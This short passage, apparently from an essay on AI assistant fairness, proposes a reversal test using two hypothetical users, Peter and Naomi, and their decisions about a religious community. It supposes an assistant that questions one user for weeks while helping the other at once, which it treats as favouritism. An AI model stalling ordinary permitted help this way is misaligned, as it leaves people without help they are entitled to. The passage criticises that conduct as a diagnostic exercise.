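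We could check whether the assistant is fair by reversing the case. Suppose Peter has no religion and is thinking of joining the same community. He has read its history, accepts that some of its claims are false and wants to join for its shared life. If the assistant questions Peter for weeks but helps Naomi straight away, it is probably favouring one way of life over another. It may treat them differently if Peter would have to sign over his savings, or if Naomi were in danger at home, but it should be able to give that reason to both.
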